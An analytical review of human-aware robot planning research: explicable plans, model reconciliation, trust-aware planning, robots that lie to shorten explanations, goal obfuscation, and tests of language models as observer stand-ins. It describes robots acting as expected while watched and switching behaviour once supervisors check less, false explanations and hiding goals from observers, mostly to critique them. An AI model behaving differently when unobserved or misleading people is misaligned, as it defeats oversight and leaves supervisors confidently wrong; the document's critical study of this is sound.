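The program can safely stop at step 3 because any later model requires at least as many corrections and can't lead to a lower-cost plan for the robot. The stopping point doesn't depend on the weight $\alpha$, so the program can store the candidates and re-score them if the designer changes $\alpha$.

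With $\alpha = 0$, the robot chooses the plan that needs the fewest corrections, regardless of the plan's cost. It may still have to give some corrections. In the paper's rescue example, the commander expects a route that is now blocked. The robot's optimal route uses newly opened passages and needs three corrections. Another route requires the robot to clear some rubble but needs only one correction, and the robot has no route that needs fewer.

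If the robot must always use an optimal plan, Chakraborti and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ to the total number of differences between the models. This works if every suboptimal plan costs at least 1 more than an optimal one. If a suboptimal plan could cost only 0.1 more, $\alpha$ would have to be ten times as large.

Finding every optimal plan for every model is slow, so the tests used a version that finds only one per model. This version can miss a good compromise, because the one plan it finds may be impossible for the robot when another optimal plan would have worked.

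### What the balancing tests showed

One test domain was a Mars rover watched by a Martian with an outdated idea of how it works. Once in position, the rover needs only one action to photograph a target. The Martian expects it to collect and report soil and rock samples first, a plan of six actions. Justifying the shorter plan can take up to six corrections to the Martian's idea of the rover. In the other domain, onlookers think a robot bartender needs two hands for work it can do with one.

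When the two models differed in two ways, all six test problems took less than a minute. With ten differences, they took from 53 seconds to 93 minutes, and the robot had to give three to six corrections. Most of this work can happen before anyone asks a question, but it is too slow for a robot that must react to a changing building.

The final version, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (2019), includes a human study that seems to share its data with the earlier experiment in which 27 people played a rescue commander. The new element is that some maps showed a compromise plan or a fully expected one instead of the robot's optimal plan.

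| | Optimal plan | Compromise | Expected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of corrections | 2.5 | 1 | none |
| Average cost to the robot | 5.5 | 8.5 | 16 |

With these averages, the expected plan scores best on the objective when $\alpha$ is below about 0.13, the compromise scores best from there up to 0.5, and the optimal plan scores best above 0.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps.

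People asked for explanations about equally often for compromise plans and optimal plans, and less often for expected plans. The team had predicted this, because compromise and optimal plans look suboptimal on the commander's map. However, the comparison is based on two maps and 54 responses, only 12 of them for compromise plans. Participants also decided whether to ask before they saw how long the explanation was, so the study can't show whether people prefer a longer route with a shorter explanation.

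The more useful finding is that some participants asked for an explanation of nearly every odd-looking plan while others seldom asked, with few in between. A single $\alpha$ would suit neither group well, so the team suggests learning it from each user. They also acknowledge that the objective counts costs from the robot's side but not the effort a person needs to check a plan.

### Explanations as actions in the plan

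MEGA treats an explanation as separate from the plan. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) turns each correction into an action with its own cost, so an ordinary planner can choose corrections along with the agent's other actions.

As in the work on redesigned environments, the planner keeps two copies of every fact. The copy $p$ records whether the fact is true, and $\mathcal{B}(p)$ records whether the person believes it. The planner allows an action only if its preconditions hold in both copies. Driving changes both the robot's position and the person's belief about it, while saying "the corridor is clear" changes only what the person believes.

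A person may not know about some of these preconditions. Suppose they think the robot can drive through debris. The planner then adds the condition

$$\mu \rightarrow \mathcal{B}(\text{path clear})$$

to the driving action, where $\mu$ is a switch that starts in the off position. While it is off, the person's belief about the path makes no difference. If the robot explains that it needs a clear path, $\mu$ turns on, and from then on the person must also believe that the path is clear.

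Physical actions can also change a person's beliefs. When a robot opens a door that the person thought was locked, the person can see that it was unlocked. The planner records this change in belief as an effect of opening the door, so the robot does not need to mention the lock.

### Valid is not the same as optimal

The paper's example is another search of a damaged building, in which a robot has to get from point P1 to P17. The commander believes that fire blocks the corridor from P2 to P3 and that the corridor from P16 to P17 is clear, but the first is actually clear and the second is blocked. Both the robot and the commander know about rubble between P5 and P6, which the robot could clear with a lot of effort.

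| Robot's route | What it tells the commander | Does the plan seem to work? | Does it seem optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 to P3 | nothing | no | no |
| P2 to P3 | P2–P3 is clear | yes | no |
| P2 to P3 | P2–P3 is clear, P16–P17 is blocked | yes | yes |
| through the rubble | nothing | yes | no |
| through the rubble | P16–P17 is blocked | yes | yes |

A planner that only has to convince the commander that the plan is valid stops at the second row. The commander then accepts that the robot can get through but still wonders why it doesn't take the route past P16, which looks cheaper. The second correction is needed only to rule out that route, not to show that the robot's own route works.

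Hidden preconditions have the same effect. If the Fetch robot only needed a valid plan, it would never explain why it tucks in its arm, because its plan already works in the person's uncorrected model. To guarantee that a plan also looks optimal, Sreedharan and colleagues have the planner check, each time it reaches the goal, whether any other plan would cost less in the person's updated model. If one would, the planner rejects its own plan.

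The team then varied the cost of each message. An ordinary action cost 10, going through a door cost 20 and clearing rubble cost 50. When each message cost 1, the robot took its optimal route through P2 and P3 and gave both corrections. When each message cost 100, it went through a door that the commander thought was locked and mentioned only the blocked corridor.

The optimal route costs 80 and needs two messages, while the door route costs 100 and needs one. The robot should therefore switch to the door once a message costs more than 20. (The printed door plan skips the move from P14 to P18. The total of 100 includes it.)

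The commander learns what the second message would have explained, but only when the robot opens the door. Until then, the robot appears to be heading for a dead end. The method evaluates the plan as a whole, so it does not penalize this temporary confusion.

In a final variation, plans that looked suboptimal were penalised instead of forbidden, and the robot took the door route without saying anything. Sreedharan and colleagues, in their later book, define this softer objective as a weighted sum of the plan's cost, the explanation's cost and the confusion that remains afterwards. With all weights equal to 1 and a cost of 100 per message, silence is the better choice on the door route if the commander's remaining doubt counts for less than 100, but nobody has measured how much such doubt should count.

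### Is one combined search faster?

The team compared the new method with the approximate version of MEGA on 75 problems in five standard domains.

| Domain | Solved by the new method | Solved by approximate MEGA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Elevator | 15 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Gripper | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Satellite | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

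The new method solved 39 problems and MEGA solved 22, but Elevator accounts for 14 of the 17 extra problems. In the other four domains together, the totals are 24 and 21. In Blocksworld, both solved the same number, and the new method took about a quarter of the time. (The paper gives a time limit of 30 minutes, but its average for a domain with no solved problems is 3,600 seconds, so the limit was probably an hour.)

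The paper includes no new human study and relies on earlier ones for evidence that such plans help people. *Planning with mental models* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024), a journal article, combines the two methods.

### Behaving as expected until people stop watching

All these methods make this trade-off within a single task. A supervisor who assigns a robot many tasks may come to trust it and check on it less often, and the robot can then use a surprising plan unobserved. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot account for these changes in trust and monitoring when it plans.

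They divide trust into levels. At level $i$, the supervisor watches a task with probability $\omega(i)$, which falls as trust rises. Before each task, the robot chooses between an explicable plan, a compromise and its optimal plan. An explicable plan raises trust by one level. For any other plan $\pi$ below the highest level, trust changes with these probabilities:

$$P(\text{up}) = 1 - \omega(i), \qquad P(\text{same}) = \omega(i)\, p_\pi, \qquad P(\text{down}) = \omega(i)\,(1 - p_\pi).$$

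Here $p_\pi$ is higher the closer the plan is to what the supervisor expects. If the supervisor does not watch the robot, trust rises because they see only that it reached its goal. Trust that is already at the highest level stays there.

The expected cost of a task is

$$(1 - \omega(i))\, C(\pi) + \omega(i)\, C_{\text{watched}}(\pi),$$

where $C(\pi)$ includes the cost of any explanation. A supervisor who sees an unexpected plan may stop the robot, so $C_{\text{watched}}$ includes a penalty for the unfinished task. The robot chooses the policy with the lowest total cost over a long series of tasks, with later tasks counting less.

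For the human study, the team gave each trust level its own task. The table lists the costs for each task in the paper's order, along with monitoring rates the team later estimated from participants' choices.

| Trust level | Probability of watching | Explicable plan | Optimal plan | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 8 | 6 | explicable |
| 2 | 0.64 | 12 | 6 | explicable |
| 3 | 0.52 | 17 | 8 | optimal |
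| 4 | 0.23 | 500 | 19 | optimal |

Ignoring later effects on trust, the optimal plan is the worse choice at trust level 1 if being watched raises its cost above about 8.8, and at level 4 if it raises the cost above 2,080. The robot's policy was the same in most of the settings tested. In a separate rover simulation, the robot behaved explicably at every trust level except the highest, and its expected cost was 57% lower than if it had always behaved explicably.

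### The supervision experiment

Seventy-nine students each supervised a robot for ten rounds. In each round they could watch the robot or earn 100 points by labelling images. They received another 100 points if the robot reached its goal and lost 200 if it failed. If they were watching, they could stop the robot and receive 50 points. After every round, a short questionnaire measured their trust on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score determined the next task.

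| Robot's behaviour | Mean trust after the last round |
|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 0.74 |
| Explicable or optimal at random | 0.55 |
| Always optimal | 0.39 |

The trust-aware robot did significantly better than the other two. Trust rose faster still when the robot was always explicable. This difference was not significant ($p = 0.149$), but the study was too small to show that the two approaches build trust equally well. Trust growth also did not differ significantly between the trust-aware and always-optimal robots ($p = 0.096$), although the final trust levels clearly did.

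The largest result was the difference in total cost, which combines the cost of the robot's plans with the time people spent watching. It averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the always-explicable one. Most of this gap must come from the level 4 task, where the team set the cost of the explicable route at 500, so six rounds of that task alone cost 3,000. With a less extreme map, the difference would be much smaller. The paper's standard deviation of 4,045 for the always-explicable group can't be right, since ten rounds could cost at most about 5,030.

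The analysis excluded everyone who had watched three rounds or fewer. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply that this removed at least 19 of the 79 participants. These participants relied most on the robot without checking it, so the study provides little evidence about how such people respond.

### Trust built on reassuring behaviour

The robot wins trust by showing its supervisor one kind of plan, then switches to another when the supervisor is less likely to look. The supervisor's early observations are therefore poor evidence about what the robot does later.

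Zahedi and colleagues defend this on the assumption that $M_R$ is correct. If the optimal plan reaches the goal, a supervisor who stops watching loses nothing and can do something else. Their experiment made the same assumption, since both the explicable and the optimal plan always reached the goal. Participants who stopped watching were therefore right to do so, and the study could not detect misplaced trust. The scoring also favoured not watching unless a participant thought the robot had more than a 40% chance of failing.

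The delivery robot whose model had no penalty for spilled drinks shows what can happen when the assumption fails. A trust-aware version would make separate trips while its supervisor was attentive, then start stacking cups on laptops once the supervisor had relaxed. The laptops were safe only because the robot did what the supervisor expected, and it would stop doing so just when that protection became necessary.

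To address this problem, Zahedi and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure of its model should allow for a small chance of failing when nobody is watching, and assume that such a failure would bring a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust. This could stop it from encouraging automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine without checking it. But the approach works only for errors the robot or its designer suspects. The delivery robot would assign no probability to a spill, because its model doesn't include spills.

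The supervisor would eventually notice the optimal plans. Suppose that seeing one always lowers trust by a level, as the team assumed in its tests, and that people watch at the rates in the table. In the long run, the robot would use its optimal plan in about 85% of tasks, and the supervisor would see it do so in about 28%. Trust would be at the highest level only 57% of the time, which casts doubt on the team's expectation that trust in this robot would eventually catch up with trust in an always-explicable one.

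Under this policy, a robot that loses enough trust goes back to explicable plans until trust recovers, then switches to its optimal plan again. It doesn't explain the plan that caused the concern. A supervisor could guard against this by checking a fixed share of tasks at random, however much they trust the robot. The robot could also explain its optimal plan before using it unobserved, so that the supervisor's trust would at least apply to the plan it carries out.

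## Whether expected behaviour gives people a true understanding

A supervisor who stops checking a trust-aware robot has seen it behave as expected many times, but may know no more about it than on the first day. Expected behaviour can even leave people worse informed, because seeing a robot do exactly what a false belief predicts gives them more reason to keep that belief.

In the bright room, the person thinks a robot can't darken the room by standing at the window. Suppose they are 90% sure of this. Suppose they also assume that a robot able to block the sun would do so nine times out of ten, because it costs the least. The robot closes the blinds to avoid surprising them. By Bayes' rule, the probability they give to "the robot can block the sun" falls from 0.1 to

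$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 1} = 0.01.$$

This inference would be sensible if the robot only minimised its costs. But the robot chose the blinds because the person expected them, and the person is now 99% sure of something false. If the blinds jam next week, the person will look for a curtain instead of asking the robot to stand at the window.

In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues trace the need for explanations to two causes. The person may be unable to reason through the problem as the planner does, or may have a different model of it. When neither applies, they write, "there is no need to explain". An explicable plan makes an explanation seem unnecessary even though the models still differ. It also makes the difference harder to discover, because a person who has seen nothing odd has no reason to ask.

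Many false beliefs about a robot are harmless. The objection matters when the person will rely on the belief to make a decision, such as whether to keep checking the robot's work.

### Three questions for an observer

A study can ask people whether they expected an action, what the agent will do next, or why it acted as it did. In the bright room, only the last of these questions exposes the false belief:

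| Question | Person's answer | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Did you expect the robot to close the blinds? | "Yes." | They were not surprised. |
| What will it do next time the room is too bright? | "Close the blinds." | They can predict it correctly. |
| Why didn't it stand at the window? | "That wouldn't have worked." | They are wrong about what it can do. |

The main studies of explicable planning, with the block towers, the simulated cars and the delivery robot, had people label or rate what they saw, which comes closest to the first question. Hanni and Zhang's taxi study also checked people's beliefs, and so found that the most explicable plan had left them wrong about the traffic.

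A correct prediction can rest on a wrong reason. Two people may both predict that a rescue robot will avoid a certain corridor, one because they know that heat damages the robot and the other because they think the door is locked. Once the fire is out, only the first person will expect the robot to use the corridor. A study could detect this difference by changing the circumstances and asking for a new prediction, which is probably more reliable than asking people to explain the robot's reasons.

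### How a short explanation becomes a lie

Model reconciliation allows only corrections that agree with the robot's own model, $M_R$. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) points out that if a designer drops this restriction, the program can choose any statement that makes the plan look best, including one that contradicts $M_R$.

In one example, a rescuer takes a winding route because rubble has blocked the direct one in several places. A teammate with an old map asks why. An honest explanation has to list every pile of rubble, because mentioning just one isn't enough. The rescuer could instead explain the whole detour with a single false claim, that a door on the direct route is blocked.

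Suppose there are three piles of rubble:

| Explanation | Statements | Does the route now look optimal? | Errors left in the teammate's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three piles of rubble | 3 | yes | 0 |
| The false claim about the door | 1 | yes | 4 |

Both explanations are complete in the technical sense, because the route is optimal in the teammate's updated model, so the test for completeness doesn't show whether the teammate understands the plan or has been misled. A search for the shortest explanation would return the lie. More generally, removing the restriction only adds candidates, so the shortest explanation can get shorter but never longer.

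True statements can similarly rely on gaps in a person's knowledge. The Fetch robot's shortest explanation, that driving requires a tucked arm, is true, but it works only as long as the person doesn't know that driving also requires a lowered torso.

### What people thought of misleading a teammate

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 online workers to imagine searching a building after an earthquake. In one group of 49, a person misled a human teammate. In a group of 50, a robot misled a human. In the remaining group of 48, the participant misled a robot. Each group judged three ways of improving the team's performance:

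| Behaviour | Person misleads person | Robot misleads person | Person misleads robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely reporting that an area is clear, to steer the teammate elsewhere | divided | divided | divided |
| Giving the false reason for a detour | mostly accepted | mostly accepted | about 60% in favour |
| Blocking a path so that the teammate has to unlock a door | ambivalent | more support | about 60% in favour |

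People tended to be clearly for or against such behaviour. Across all the scenarios, they judged a robot that misled a person much as they judged a person who did so. They were about ten percentage points more lenient when the robot was the one misled.

Participants then had to suppose that the teammate would find out. Opinion on the false report about the area was already divided and changed little. Support for blocking the path fell, and giving the false reason no longer had majority support unless the teammate was a robot. Some people evidently approved of the lie only as long as it stayed secret, and such approval is a poor basis for building lies into a machine that someone will use every day.

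In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), a longer version of the paper, Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that the public is positive towards lying for the greater good, at least in the abstract. Their data don't fully support this. Both 60% figures are for misleading a robot, and with 48 people, the margin of error is about 14 points. In each question, the behaviour also achieved its purpose, so nobody had to consider a lie that backfired. The question about the blocked path asked whether it was fine to "provide this untrue information", although blocking a path provides no information.

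Participants also judged the explanation that two parts of the building have no connection on the upper side of the map, which was true, although the planner had not reasoned in those terms. Only 15% of the group with a human teammate objected, and over half approved. Support was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation to a person. People seem content with a true fact that justifies the plan, even if it doesn't describe how the planner found it.

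### Hiding a goal with the calculation that reveals it

A robot can also keep someone uninformed without saying anything false. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) uses one search procedure both to reveal a goal to a partner and to hide it from an adversary. The observer knows what the robot can do and has a list of candidate goals, but only partly sees the robot's actions.

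The planner keeps track of $b$, the set of states that the observer still considers possible. If $\Gamma(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ produces from $s$, and $O$ gives what the observer perceives, then after an observation $o$ the set becomes

$$b' = \{\, \Gamma(s,a) : s \in b \text{ and } O(a, \Gamma(s,a)) = o \,\}.$$

When the plan ends, the planner counts the candidate goals that hold in at least one state in the set. A legible plan leaves at most $j$ such goals, and an obfuscating plan leaves at least $k$.

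The team demonstrated this with a Fetch robot that adds sugar to a cup while a person tries to work out whether the ingredient is sugar or salt. To hide the answer, the robot asks the person to stir something, then adds sugar from an unlabelled container. The distracted person notices only that it added an ingredient, so both goals remain possible. To reveal the answer, the robot asks the person to pass the labelled sugar, which draws their attention to it and leaves only one possible goal.

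In tests on 35 planning problems, the obfuscating plans were longer on average because they included actions that wasted time. In Blocksworld, they averaged 9.3 observed steps against 6.9. Four problems had no clear plan because no plan ruled out enough goals.

The method counts goals only at the end, so it gives no credit for revealing one early. The paper suggests that a robot building a chair should begin with the seat, which no table has, rather than the legs, but the two orders score the same on the paper's own measure. Legibility, as Dragan and colleagues define it, would reward starting with the seat.

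A single plan can also inform one observer and keep another in the dark. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, describe a truck that has to deliver two of four packages. Two are at factory A and two at factory B. A partner can tell which factory each loaded package comes from, while an adversary can't tell any of the packages apart. The plan's score is the number of goals still possible for the adversary minus the number still possible for the partner, divided by the largest difference there could be:

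| Truck loads | Pairs possible for the partner | Pairs possible for the adversary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one package from each factory | 4 | 6 | (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4 |
| both packages from A | 1 | 6 | (6 − 1)/5 = 1 |

This works only if the customer doesn't mind which packages arrive and the truck has accurate information about what each observer can detect. Plans with the same score can also differ in an important way. A plan that left one pair for the partner and three for the adversary would score 0.4 too, but the partner would know the answer for certain. The team therefore lets the designer set separate limits for each observer.

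An adversary with a copy of the planning program can defeat simple obfuscation by running it once for each candidate goal and checking which run produces the observed behaviour. To prevent this, Sreedharan and colleagues have the robot pick a random set of $k$ goals that includes the real one and plan for a random member of the set. The robot then looks for a plan that reaches its real goal but produces the same observations as the first plan.

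Obfuscation leaves observers uncertain, and if they know this, they can look for more information, whereas a lie leaves them confident and wrong, so they see no need to look. The robot that silently closes the blinds says nothing untrue, but it is closer to a liar than to a robot guarding a secret recipe because it also leaves the observer confidently mistaken.

### Privacy, consent and volunteering the truth

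Some observers have no right to be informed. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of an eavesdropper who can infer a password from the timing of someone's keystrokes. A company may also want to keep its recipe secret from a visitor, but a person who is going to eat the food may need to know what is in it. The calculation doesn't distinguish between these two observers, so the designer decides who gets clarity by choosing either a minimum $k$ or a maximum $j$.

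Consent is a better defence of explicable behaviour than of lies. If the person in the bright room knows that the robot does whatever people expect, even when it has a better option, then the robot is equally likely to close the blinds whether or not it can block the sun. The person's estimate of the probability that it can therefore stays at 0.1 instead of falling to 0.01. Telling people once how the robot chooses its plans would stop expected behaviour from strengthening their false beliefs, though it wouldn't correct those beliefs.

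It is less clear how anyone could consent to lies. Chakraborti and Kambhampati draw on medicine, where doctors have long debated whether to withhold the truth for a patient's good, and where support for doing so has declined. They cite *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a court found a surgeon at fault for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient didn't have to prove that they would have refused the operation. Placebos raise another problem because they work only while patients trust their doctors, and that trust weakens once people know that doctors deceive them. Someone who had agreed to a robot's occasional white lies would likewise have reason to doubt every explanation it gave.

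Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that the medical comparison has limits. A patient temporarily accepts an unequal relationship to recover their independence, but people's relationships with machines generally have no such end point. People may also not realise there is anything to consent to. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that harm can follow when someone thinks a system is a simple tool while it is building a model of them.

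The remaining reply is to combine expected behaviour with explanation. The combined search described in the previous section does not do this by itself when the person already expects the plan, because each correction then raises the total without any benefit. In the bright room, closing the blinds has a plan cost 3 higher than standing at the window. With $\alpha = 0.25$, closing them silently scores 0.75, while explaining one fact and standing at the window scores 1, so the robot, which minimises the score, closes the blinds and the person learns nothing.

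A designer could add a penalty $w$ for each remaining false belief. Silence would then score $0.75 + w$, so the robot would explain itself once $w$ exceeded 0.25. The robot could also close the blinds now and mention the alternative later, when the person has time to listen. Either way, the designer has to decide which false beliefs are worth correcting, because correcting all of them would require the full model patch that shorter explanations were meant to avoid.

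### Can a language model stand in for the observer?

All these calculations need an estimate of what people will think, and asking people is slow. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, tested whether a robot could get this estimate from a language model instead. It used the autumn 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the problems with the test would affect newer models too.

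The team wrote 20 situations, one for each combination of five domains and four kinds of behaviour: explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscatory. In each prompt, they described the robot, its goal and its plan, defined the kind of behaviour, and asked, yes or no, whether an observer would see the plan that way. They then asked for the reason, to be chosen from a list. The team also put the questions to 100 people, 20 for each domain, and decided in advance which answers were correct.

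| Behaviour | People who gave the "correct" answer | Range across the five domains |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | 44% | 30–60% |
| Legible | 80% | 65–90% |
| Predictable | 83% | 75–90% |
| Obfuscatory | 75% | 55–90% |

The paper reports that people averaged at least 69% in every domain and treats this as confirmation that the situations are sound. But people agreed with the researchers on explicability less than half the time, which the average does not show. The researchers expected the Fetch robot's tucking and crouching to puzzle observers, but only 6 of 20 participants gave the expected answer. GPT-4 did call that plan inexplicable, but participants rated its explanation 2.4 out of 5 on average, the lowest of its 20 explanations.

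This matters a great deal for a stand-in, which is meant to predict what people think. A language model whose answers always matched the researchers' would have differed from most participants in three of the five explicability situations. The team compared GPT-4 with people directly and found no significant difference, but their test compared overall distributions of answers. A model could pass it by being right as often as people are, even if it was right about different situations.

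On the original prompts, GPT-4 did much better than chance. The team then made three changes:

- **An irrelevant detail.** In one prompt, the robot wears a label that reads "Not a Legible Agent", along with information that should make the label irrelevant. GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four kinds of behaviour.
- **An observer who can't see.** The prompt adds that the observer can't see the robot, which makes "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 gave it in only 1 of 20 situations.
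- **Repetition.** The team asked each question ten times at the highest randomness setting, and GPT-4 switched between yes and no.

The repetition test is harsh, because a high randomness setting is supposed to vary the answers. The other failure is more serious. GPT-4 nearly always ignored whether the observer could see the robot, which is basic to predicting the observer's reaction.

To check that people cope with such changes, the team showed 20 participants a video of a real Fetch robot picking up a block and stepping towards one of two goals. Ninety per cent found the movement legible, and 85% still did when the robot wore a label too small to read. When the team blurred the robot, 75% chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that could process images reported that it couldn't see the blurred robot, but then answered the legibility question incorrectly. People were more consistent here,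 but the video covered only one of the 20 situations.

Verma and colleagues conclude that language models have no theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. A robot designer does not need the model to have this ability. An ordinary program can use a sensor to check whether anybody is watching and consult the language model only when somebody is. The designer does need evidence that, in each situation, the model's answers match those of the people who will work with the robot.

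### When the agent is itself a language model

When applying these methods to an agent that runs on a language model, such as one that edits software or books travel, it is easier to find out what behaviour people expect than to check the agent's explanations. People could compare pairs of its action sequences and choose the more expected one, as they did for explicable policy search. But nobody has written down the agent's own model, $M_R$, so there is nothing to check an explanation against.

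Sreedharan and colleagues describe a partial solution for agents whose internal model isn't in human terms. The user names concepts that seem relevant, and a program learns to recognise each one. It then samples situations in which an action works and discards any concept missing from at least one of them. Those that remain may be preconditions. Suppose a concept is present in half of all situations and has an even chance of being a precondition. If it is present in all five sampled situations, the probability that it isn't a precondition falls to 3%. If no concept remains, the program shows the user a situation where the action works and one where it fails, and prompts the user to identify what differs.

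The method needs a simulator or something like it, and it shows when an action works but not why the agent chose it. Asking a language-model agent for its reasons would be easier but would give weak evidence, because training on people's approval could teach it to give the reasons they expect, just as explicable policy search trains a robot to behave as they expect.
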